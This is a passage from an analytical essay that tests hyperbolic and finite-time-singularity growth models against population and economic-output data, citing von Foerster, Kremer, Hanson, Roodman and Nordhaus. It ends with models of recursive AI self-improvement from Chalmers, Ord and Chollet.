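This delay misled people who checked only the total population. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The second title was accurate, since the world had about 5 billion people in 1987 and the formula gave 4.7 billion. But the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years by then, so anyone who compared rates instead of totals could have seen that growth was departing from the curve.

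The table below makes that comparison. For the last column, I drew the hyperbola with p = 2 that passes through the population at the start and end of each period, and calculated when it becomes infinite.

| Period | Population, billions | Recorded growth per year | Formula's growth per year | Date of infinity from this period alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1987 | 3 to 5 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2027 |
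| 1987–1998 | 5 to 6 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2053 |
| 1998–2010 | 6 to 7 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 2082 |
| 2010–2026 | 7 to 8.3 | 1.1% | 18% | 2112 |

The first row is very close to the 1960 prediction. After that, the predicted date of infinity gets later by more than a year for each year that passes. Over the last three periods, the average number of people added each year fell slightly, from about 91 million to 83 million and then 81 million, so p was a little below zero. The exponent that von Foerster treated as a constant of human history had therefore dropped by about 2 within a few decades. Growth has been slower than even an ordinary exponential, since 1.9% a year from 1960 would have produced more than 10 billion people by now.

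### Twelve thousand years of population data

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against calendar time, which suits a hyperbola better than the log-log plot of 1960. When p = 2, 1/N falls in a straight line and crosses zero at the pole, so nobody has to choose the date beforehand.

He found that the population did not follow a single hyperbola. From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE it grew exponentially and took nearly 2,000 years to double. (The paper's abstract gives a growth time of 2,080 years, but the text gives 2,800. The abstract's figure seems to be a typo with two digits transposed, since only 2,800 fits the data.) Growth then became faster than exponential, following the mixed equation with both an N and an N² term. From around 1700 to 2000, the population followed a much steeper hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030.

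The date predicted in 1960 for infinite population has therefore shifted by only about three years after another 65 years of data. But Yakovenko's fit to the period before 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. On current estimates, Elizabeth I would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, not 110. The predicted date is stable only for forecasts made during the last and steepest part of the curve.

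Running the 1960 formula backwards also shows this. It gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, about half the figure from Yakovenko's curve, and 16 million in 10,000 BCE, compared with 4.5 million in his data. Von Foerster and colleagues extended it much further back for fun and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

Even the modern part of the record fixes the date less firmly than a stated error of 5.5 years suggests, because a different exponent can compensate for a later date. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and needed exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all fairly close to 1. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because it also lets him fit the years since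 2000, but that fit depends on the formula he chose for the slowdown.

He attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, citing a nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. The timing makes sense, and people clearly caused the extra carbon dioxide. But the relation is weak evidence that fossil fuels determined how fast the population grew, because two quantities that both accelerate smoothly over the same three centuries will often look linearly related.

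For the years after 2000, Yakovenko borrowed a method that physicists use to stop a quantity from crossing zero:

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²) / C

C is a constant. Far from 2030 this is almost exactly the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 the 32 keeps the right-hand side above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. He suggests that the cutoff reflects the length of a human life. In a hyperbola with p = 2, the time the population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current growth rate equals the time left until the pole. That time cannot keep shrinking once it is about as short as a human life.

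The lifespan argument plausibly explains why growth would slow, but it does not imply a peak in 2030. The formula is symmetrical, so any fit must put the peak at the date when the old formula reached infinity, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise, here to 5.8 billion by 2062. That already looks doubtful. Pielke gives the United Nations' estimate for 2026 as about 8.3 billion, slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, and its projected peak as about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. (Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's.) Yakovenko allows that the peak might come a decade or two later than he predicts.

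The physicist Sergei Kapitza had instead applied the cutoff to the number of people added each year, which gives a population that levels off without declining. Yakovenko rejects this because in Kapitza's version that number peaks at the pole, but it had already peaked by about 2000. Since the infinity can be removed in more than one way, the hyperbola doesn't determine whether a plateau or a decline comes next.

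### The infinite date as a deadline

The 1960 paper predicted an infinite population in 2026 only on the condition stated in its subtitle, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* (2026) therefore treats the date as the point beyond which the model can't be extended. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) describes the curve as a singularity that was cancelled. The joke is slightly misleading, since the population could never have become infinite.

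The curve was still informative. If a hyperbola fits the past well but predicts an impossible future, whatever produced the growth has to change before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Pielke credits the paper with showing that the trend could not last another century, and it did not. An exponential gives no such deadline, so we would have to look for one in the supply of land or food.

A finite-time singularity gives the latest date by which a model must fail, but the model can fail much sooner, as the population formula did. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), demographers objected that the doubling time could not shrink without limit when a pregnancy alone takes nine months. The formula's doubling time reached nine months in the middle of 2025. The fastest growth that real countries have managed sets a tighter limit. Kenya, one of the extreme cases, grew by about 4%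 a year around 1980, and the formula required that rate of the whole world by 2002. Growth actually began to slow in the 1960s, some sixty years before the formula's pole.

It is also little help in predicting what form the failure will take. In 1960 the curve was compatible with famine, war, laws against large families, or parents deciding to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to cut the birth rate by about half. Nobody built it, but SciTechDaily notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Pielke attributes the fall mainly to families' choices as incomes rose, schooling spread and people moved to cities. He also points to the enormous harm governments did when they treated population growth as a problem to be controlled, as in India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s and China's one-child policy.

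A warning can help prevent what it describes, as speakers argued at a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark the date. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports their examples of acid rain and the ozone layer. The 1960 paper can't have done much to slow population growth, because the growth rate peaked within a few years of its publication, too soon for a magazine sensation to have changed how many children people had worldwide.

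Of the four kinds of discontinuity, population went through a change in growth rate, which fell gradually. Someone reading the curve in 1960 could have correctly concluded that the old pattern of growth would break by about 2026, but would have been wrong to expect the break to feel like a singularity.

The first of the equations above, dN/dt = FN, stopped holding. People kept accumulating knowledge, but richer and better-educated parents stopped using it to raise larger families. This could happen without invention slowing down, so the end of hyperbolic population growth does not rule out faster growth in something that doesn't depend on the birth rate, such as output per person.

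## Economic output over thousands of years as one accelerating curve or several steps

World economic output is the number of people multiplied by the average amount each produces. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output and population rose together. Since then output has grown faster than population. Between 2000 and 2019 output doubled, while population grew by only about a quarter. We therefore need to check output separately for past breaks and for signs of a new one.

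### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of why growth had accelerated for so long. He assumed that land is fixed, that population rises until each person has just enough to live on, and that more people have more ideas. In a simplified form, let A stand for technology and P for population:

output = A√P

The square root expresses crowding, since twice as many people on the same land produce only 41% more. If each person needs one unit of output to survive, population settles where A√P = P, which means that P = A². A 1% improvement in technology then feeds about 2% more people. Now suppose that technology improves at the rate kP, in proportion to the number of people who might have an idea. Population grows twice as fast:

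dP/dt = 2kP²

This is the population formula with p = 2, now derived from an argument about food and invention.

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes how Kremer tested the model. Kremer used population estimates going back a million years to measure how the growth rate between successive estimates depended on the population at the start of each interval. In the data up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22 (standard error 0.11), so doubling the population multiplied the growth rate by about 2.3. Another version of the test gave a power of 1.03, whereas exponential growth would have given a power of zero.

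Kremer compared population growth with population size instead of time, so he didn't have to choose a date at which the curve becomes infinite, and the objection to Kurzweil's Countdown chart does not apply. But if the growth rate had jumped twice in history, it would also have been higher, on average, when there were more people. His result rules out one steady exponential but does not show that the acceleration was smooth.

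### Hanson's three modes

Hanson thought economic growth had sped up in several jumps. On 5 June 1998, three months before the debate on Vinge, he told the Extropians list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) that the history of the world economy looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes. The full argument is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised until the end of 2000. He took economic historian Brad DeLong's series of world output, replaced its oldest figures, and fitted three exponentials to 54 data points covering two million years.

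| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson's formula lets each switch between growth modes be sharp or gradual. It gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, a rate nobody has observed in the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. The fitted switch to industry is so gradual that it is only half complete in 2020. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, fits almost as well and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra mode from 1730 to 1903 that Hanson found hard to interpret.

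The date of 2020 has passed, so we can now check the version Hanson preferred. Halfway through a switch, the formula's growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, here about 5.5% a year, so growth should have averaged a little more than 5% over the two decades before. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. DeLong's series also allows for better and more varied goods, but that adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly. The four-exponential version has a better record. When Hanson fitted it to the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, and the actual figure was 37.

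Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode might be. Farming doubled output about 250 times as quickly as hunting had, and industry about 150 times as quickly as farming. Hunting was about 150 times as fast as the growth of animal brains, which he counted as an earlier mode. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

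Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but it comes from three ratios, one of which compares economies with brains. The estimate also changed. In June 1998 he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, while the abstract of December 2000, which says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, gives the doubling time in days. His dates for the new mode are even less precise. If industry brought only as much growth as the earlier economic modes, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he settled on a transition that would happen within about a century, take less than five years, and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

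In April 2000, Hanson told the list about a revision that he said predicted an economic "singularity". He meant a change in growth rate, and his formula stays finite at every date.

### How two exponentials imitate a hyperbola

Hanson's steps and Kremer's curve are hard to tell apart because a switch between two exponentials looks hyperbolic while it lasts. Suppose an economy has a large sector growing by 0.1% a year and a tiny one growing by 3%. Neither growth rate changes, but the fast sector becomes a larger share of the total, so the total grows faster as it gets bigger. The last column of the table shows a hyperbola with p = 2 that passes through the totals for years 100 and 200.

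| Year | Slow sector | Fast sector | Total | Growth of total | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 100 | 111 | 19 | 130 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 150 | 116 | 84 | 200 | 1.3% | 205 |
| 200 | 122 | 369 | 491 | 2.3% | 491 |
| 220 | 125 | 667 | 792 | 2.5% | 1,111 |
| 236 | | | | | infinite |
| 260 | 130 | 2,176 | 2,306 | 2.8% | – |

The hyperbola stays within 4% of the true total for a century. Anyone with only those hundred years of data would predict that the total becomes infinite in year 236, when growth is actually about to settle at 3%.

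Hanson found a possible example of such a fast sector in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The world economy took around a century to double at that time, but later sped up to about the same pace. He considered this only weak evidence that science drove the change.

By his own measure, the three-mode model fits the record much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But it has eight adjustable numbers, compared with the hyperbola's two or three.

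The steps also rise at nearly the same slope as the curve. Across Hanson's two switches, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output, which corresponds to a p of about 1.9. If the steps continued forever, output would also become infinite in finite time. Eight doublings at 6.3 years each take about fifty years, eight at two weeks each take about four months, and the next eight would take less than a day. Roodman made this point in the comments under a 2020 post by Ben Garfinkel, though Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series. The practical difference is that on a smooth curve growth should be speeding up now, while with steps the growth rate can stay flat for a long time and then jump.

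### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman wanted to know whether the jumps could be mere luck around a smooth curve. His model, in words, is:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people invest in future growth, and δ stands for wear and loss. The exponent B, which equals p − 1, measures how strongly the size of output affects its growth. A plague or a good invention changes Y, and therefore all later growth. Roodman estimated the constants by choosing the values that made the output figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019 most probable. Then he ran the model thousands of times to see what other histories it would produce.

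Roodman didn't regard this as blind curve-fitting, because standard growth theory gives the same behaviour once an economy can invest in technology. In an illustration for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, he started with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of one. In the first generation, people invest that output and double each input. Twice the labour, capital and skills give twice the output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is four. In the next generation, investing those four units raises each input from two to six and output to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Textbook models assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and Roodman wrote that their steady growth comes from this assumption.

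Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, implies a similar range of 0.5 to 0.75. In half of Roodman's simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The simulated chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but it is that small only because the formula doesn't allow the pattern to change.

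The median date has also moved later as data have been added. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. Using DeLong's output figures up to 2000 gave a median of 2022.

Roodman's model can also test whether the industrial revolution broke with the past. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to data up to the previous date, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. The four data points since 1990 are all unusually low compared with the model's predictions. Independent random shocks would not produce such runs of highs and lows. So nineteenth-century growth was faster than the smooth curve predicts, and recent growth has been slower and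 steadier.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) finds the revolution almost perfectly on trend, using what it calls a "very crude analysis". Its graph plots doubling time against output on logarithmic scales. Because growth rates in the record span five powers of ten, a tripling of the growth rate takes up only about a tenth of the graph's height. A graph can therefore hide a break, just as critics of the singularity complain that it can create one. On Roodman's log-log plot, both the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples".

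The industrial revolution is the clearest historical case of a change in growth rate, one of the four kinds of discontinuity. Growth took more than a century to reach its modern pace, so the change was not sudden for the people who lived through it.

### How good the early numbers are

Both sides rely on figures for times when nobody was measuring output. In *WEEK 2*, notes for his economic history course, DeLong (2026) introduces the longest-run numbers as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated population of four million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. To fill the gap between then and 1 CE, he assumed that income rose along with population. Under the same assumption, average income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think it rose in Europe after the Black Death.

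Roodman checked what would happen if the early figures were all too high or all too low, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. An error in a single estimate is a bigger problem for judging whether growth came in steps, because it makes growth look too fast on one side of that date and too slow on the other.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel compared a hyperbola with a single step up in growth during the centuries around the industrial revolution, and concluded that the evidence fits the step at least as well. When he ran a test like Kremer's on population data that ended in 1700, he estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

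Christiano answered him in the comments. Population grew about fivefold between the time of Christ and 1700. At that rate, it would have multiplied 13,000 times between 10,000 BCE and the time of Christ, while Yakovenko's figures imply about 40. No plausible error is that large, so growth must have sped up before 1700. But Christiano also calculated that if the estimate for the time of Christ were too low and population had only doubled by 1500, a constant rate would imply about a 100-fold increase before Christ, which he found much easier to believe. Much of the case for acceleration between farming and industry thus depends on how many people were alive two thousand years ago. Roodman used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for that date.

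Roodman also objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, when any B above zero leads to a finite-time singularity. Garfinkel's range is evidence against Kremer's value, but it is consistent with almost any amount of acceleration between zero and Roodman's estimate.

Because the numbers were so weak, Garfinkel gave weight to what historians know about how people lived. Farming societies got their energy from muscle, wood and wind, most people could not read, and organised research hardly existed. He thought it plausible that an economy without these limits would grow faster. In one account he cited, by the historian Robert Allen, a trade boom made English wages unusually high. High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and invention then sustained growth.

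Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, because it requires explaining why they all changed at once. If they changed at different times, the result would be gradual. He found the case for a break stronger for the beginning of farming, when people start to get more of their food from growing it than from finding it. Garfinkel answered that the industrial changes did come within a few centuries of one another and that historians often link them in a chain, but he ended up finding the two views about equally plausible. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays on this being "the most important century" mention the accelerating pattern, calls the fit reasonable "though ambiguous" in *A note on historical economic growth*.

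That seems about right for the period before 1500. The data for the last two centuries are far better, and they fit steps more closely than a smooth curve. Growth rose above the curve, then fell below it.

### Why the acceleration stopped around 1960

In his 2019 essay about the cancelled singularity, the blogger Scott Alexander drew on conversations with Christiano to argue that industry weakened the loop in Kremer's model, because richer societies put their wealth into machines instead of larger families. A tractor can multiply a farmer's work but can't invent anything, so economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960, when population growth did.

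On this view, total output continued along the same curve through the industrial revolution. Technology had begun to improve faster than the population could grow, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of more people.

The timing fits, but the explanation is incomplete. In Kremer's model, the pace of invention depends on world population, which has nearly tripled since 1960, so technology should now be improving nearly three times as fast as it did then. Instead, output per person in the United States, which has long been close to the technological frontier, has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Something else must have held invention back. The usual explanation, which Roodman discusses and Alexander mentions, is that new ideas have become harder to find.

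Alexander thought AI might repair the loop. If money can buy computers that do research, even ones no cleverer than people, then wealth can again produce more researchers, without the wait for children to grow up. Roodman's equations support this logic. In his version with several inputs, output can explode even when each new idea is harder to find than the last, provided that the economy can buy more of every input, including labour. People no longer have more children as they get richer, so the extra labour would have to come from elsewhere. Whether AI can supply it depends on how much research a computer can do, and the economic record before AI contains no evidence about that.

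### Tests for an approaching break

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs of a singularity, by which he meant a point after which computing and AI sharply accelerate economic growth. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, the share of income going to machines keeps rising as their supply grows, and growth accelerates.

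Another of Hanson's blog posts, *Failed Singularity Model*, describes a typical run with a constant number of workers, machines that improve by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth speeds up even though innovation doesn't. Once machines do nearly all the work, output depends on their number and quality. A fixed share of output buys new machines, so the number of machines grows faster as their quality improves, and the growth rate rises by 10% a year. This is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, so output doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

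It can also take a very long time to begin. At an elasticity of 1.25, machine power per worker has to increase nearly two-million-fold to raise the machines' share of income from a third to nine-tenths. If machines improved by 10% a year and nobody built any extra ones, that would take about 150 years.

Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy on this path should show. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and capital's share of income should be approaching 100%. According to Hanson, the best estimates for four of the six pointed in the opposite direction. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that productivity growth was slowing and reports that Nordhaus concluded there would be no singularity before 2100. Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021.

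These tests are good evidence that no slow build-up was under way in the 2010s, but they provide little evidence for or against a sudden switch. In Hanson's example of a new mode in 2041, growth is less than half a per cent above its usual rate in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041, which would raise a 4% rate to about 4.2%. No economic statistic could distinguish such small changes from ordinary noise, so Nordhaus's tests would still have found nothing in 2040.

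A newer test casts doubt even on exponential growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They compared growth by a constant percentage with growth by a constant amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% when it reaches 200. Growth by a constant amount fitted better across countries and periods, even when they began by treating it as unlikely, and it also matched professional forecasts. In the terms used for population, this kind of growth means that p is close to zero.

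The yearly gain has not always been constant, however. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), an earlier paper, reports that yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, with nearly straight-line growth in between. The pattern is again a series of steps, smaller and more frequent than Hanson's. Straight-line growth gives no sign of when the next step will come, so these results make continuous acceleration less likely without ruling out another jump.

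A warning might come from a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate, as the journals were in 1750. Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and ten points a year or two later. But computer hardware had long been growing that fast without the rest of the economy following. Hanson thought fast-growing sectors almost always slow down because the size of the economy around them limits their growth, and that they very rarely transform the whole economy.

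## Whether AI improving AI would produce runaway growth

AI research might be an exception to Hanson's rule that fast-growing sectors slow down, because AI could do the research that improves AI. Each improvement could then speed up the next, and this argument for an explosion doesn't depend on charts of population or output. Chalmers set out Good's version of the argument in numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

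### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

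"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise allows for exceptions he called defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

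The explosion comes from the third premise. A machine that is more intelligent than its creators should be able to design a better machine than they could, and that machine should be able to design a better one still. This argument relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

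Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. If a 10% improvement leads to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, a series that starts at 100 goes to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and never gets past about 121. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good's argument requires, but there is no explosion.

The premises also leave open how long each generation takes. Chalmers supported "soon after" by separately assuming that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

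He also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. He thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise this way than the ability to be happy.

### What sets the exponent

Whether growth speeds up depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. The population formula can express this if A, the machines' ability, replaces the number of people:

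dA/dt = kA^p

As before, growth is exponential when p is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when p is above 1. Recent economic models of AI derive p from two opposing effects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, starts from a 1995 model of invention by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Growth is slower than exponential if the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero.

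Now let AI systems do the research. In this version A stands for their efficiency, so doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

So p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down. In the table, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

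| λ | β | p | Tenth doubling takes | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 years | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 year | never |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 7.7 years |

Whether growth slows down or explodes depends on small changes in two numbers that nobody has measured well. Ord also points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no machine cleverer than the first. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

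### The objection that easy gains come first

Hanson objected in 1998 that researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. This corresponds to a large β in Jones's equation. Evidence from other industries supports him. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite research finding that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors required more and more research effort.

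*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the best reply to the objection that improvements get harder. It accepts that each improvement can take more work than the last, but argues that progress can still speed up if the amount of work people and machines can do in a given time grows faster than the difficulty. Writing, printing and digital networks helped in this way by saving later workers from repeating earlier work. For example, suppose that each doubling of ability takes 50% more work than the last, but also doubles the amount of work done per year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. Ability would become infinite after four years.

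Hanson's point doesn't rule out an explosion, but it shows that a self-improving machine isn't enough to produce one. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point against Good, arguing that an explosion might not follow if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. Chalmers's premises don't settle the matter, because he assumes proportionality. Anyone who predicts that growth will keep accelerating needs evidence for that assumption. Most of the evidence from other fields points the other way, but it comes from industries whose products could not do research. Data from those industries can help estimate β, but the strength of the feedback has to be measured in AI itself.

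### Chollet's model of linear progress

In the blog post *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the feedback would die out. He claimed that science progresses roughly linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He wrote that physics did not get 50 times better between 1940 and 1990, and may have progressed slightly less than in the previous fifty years.

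Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 effort points each and chose the remaining discoveries that would give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but an exponential that falls from 801 to 310 would next fall to 120, so the decline after the first researcher is much gentler than he claimed.

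He then imagined an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery helps it find the next one faster, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before. The total value of its discoveries therefore approaches a limit, and so does its speed. The discoveries keep shrinking while the time each one takes levels off, so its rate of progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, the AI could sustain linear progress, or do better if the resources grew fast enough.

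The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that discoveries shrink by a constant factor, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Chollet took this assumption from his simulation of a small, finite field, and he said he had no data. He acknowledged that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply of discoveries were unlimited, and that it could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. Because his model allows for early exponential progress, it doesn't rule out a drastic break before the slowdown.

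Another problem with his claim that science progresses linearly is that it depends on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 100 points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Nobody has shown whether ratings or odds are the right measure of chess ability, and the right measure of progress in physics is even less clear.

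A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is when the original measure has no ceiling but the new one does. For example, if a machine's error rate falls from one in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand and then to zero, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that nothing impossible has happened in that case.

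### Why generation time matters

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. By taking it into account, he separates two kinds of explosive growth that the usual equation does not distinguish. Both are faster than any exponential, but only one reaches infinity at a finite date.

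Suppose that ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If the growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that improvements arrive only once a year, each adding the square of the current ability. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and about 10 trillion after six years. Every doubling takes less time than the one before, but ability is finite in every year because only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

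To reach infinity by a given date, the machines would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it. Ord proves that this takes two things. The generation times must shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and ability must grow without limit. Neither can make up for the lack of the other, as two of his examples show:

- The nth round takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. The growth is almost unimaginably fast, but ability never becomes infinite, because the times add up to more than any number of years.
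- The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the times add up to about 100 years, at which point ability would be infinite.

The second machine would be unimpressive for most of the century. It would reach infinity because the time between rounds of improvement keeps shrinking, and the size of each gain hardly matters.

If a round has a minimum length, the first condition fails and the vertical asymptote disappears. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. A system can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* similarly puts the shortest delays in software and the longest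 in chip production, which requires new factories. Running many projects at once doesn't restore the asymptote. In Ord's continuous version of the model, a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents it.

A chart of accelerating progress is not enough to show a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense, which requires ability to become infinite within a finite time. Suppose that ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising, but ability would still be finite after any number of months.

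### A worked example with a floor of one month

Suppose that AI systems take over AI research on 1 January 2027 and that each round of improvement doubles their ability. The first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, but no round can take less than a month.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Date completed | Ability compared with the start |
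|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 1 January 2029 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 January 2030 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 1 July 2030 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 1 October 2030 | 16 |
| 5th | 6 weeks | mid-November 2030 | 32 |
| 6th | 1 month | mid-December 2030 | 64 |
| 17th | 1 month | mid-November 2031 | 131,072 |

The floor takes effect in mid-November 2030, nearly four years after the start, because the sixth doubling would otherwise take about three weeks. Ability would become infinite on 1 January 2031 without the floor, but instead it is between 64 and 128 times its starting level on that date and continues to grow as before.

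In the following year, from mid-November 2030 to mid-November 2031, ability still doubles twelve times, a 4,096-fold increase. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, that would have taken until 2054. Growth is now an ordinary exponential, but it is 24 times as fast as it was in 2027. Of the four kinds of discontinuity, this is a change in growth rate.

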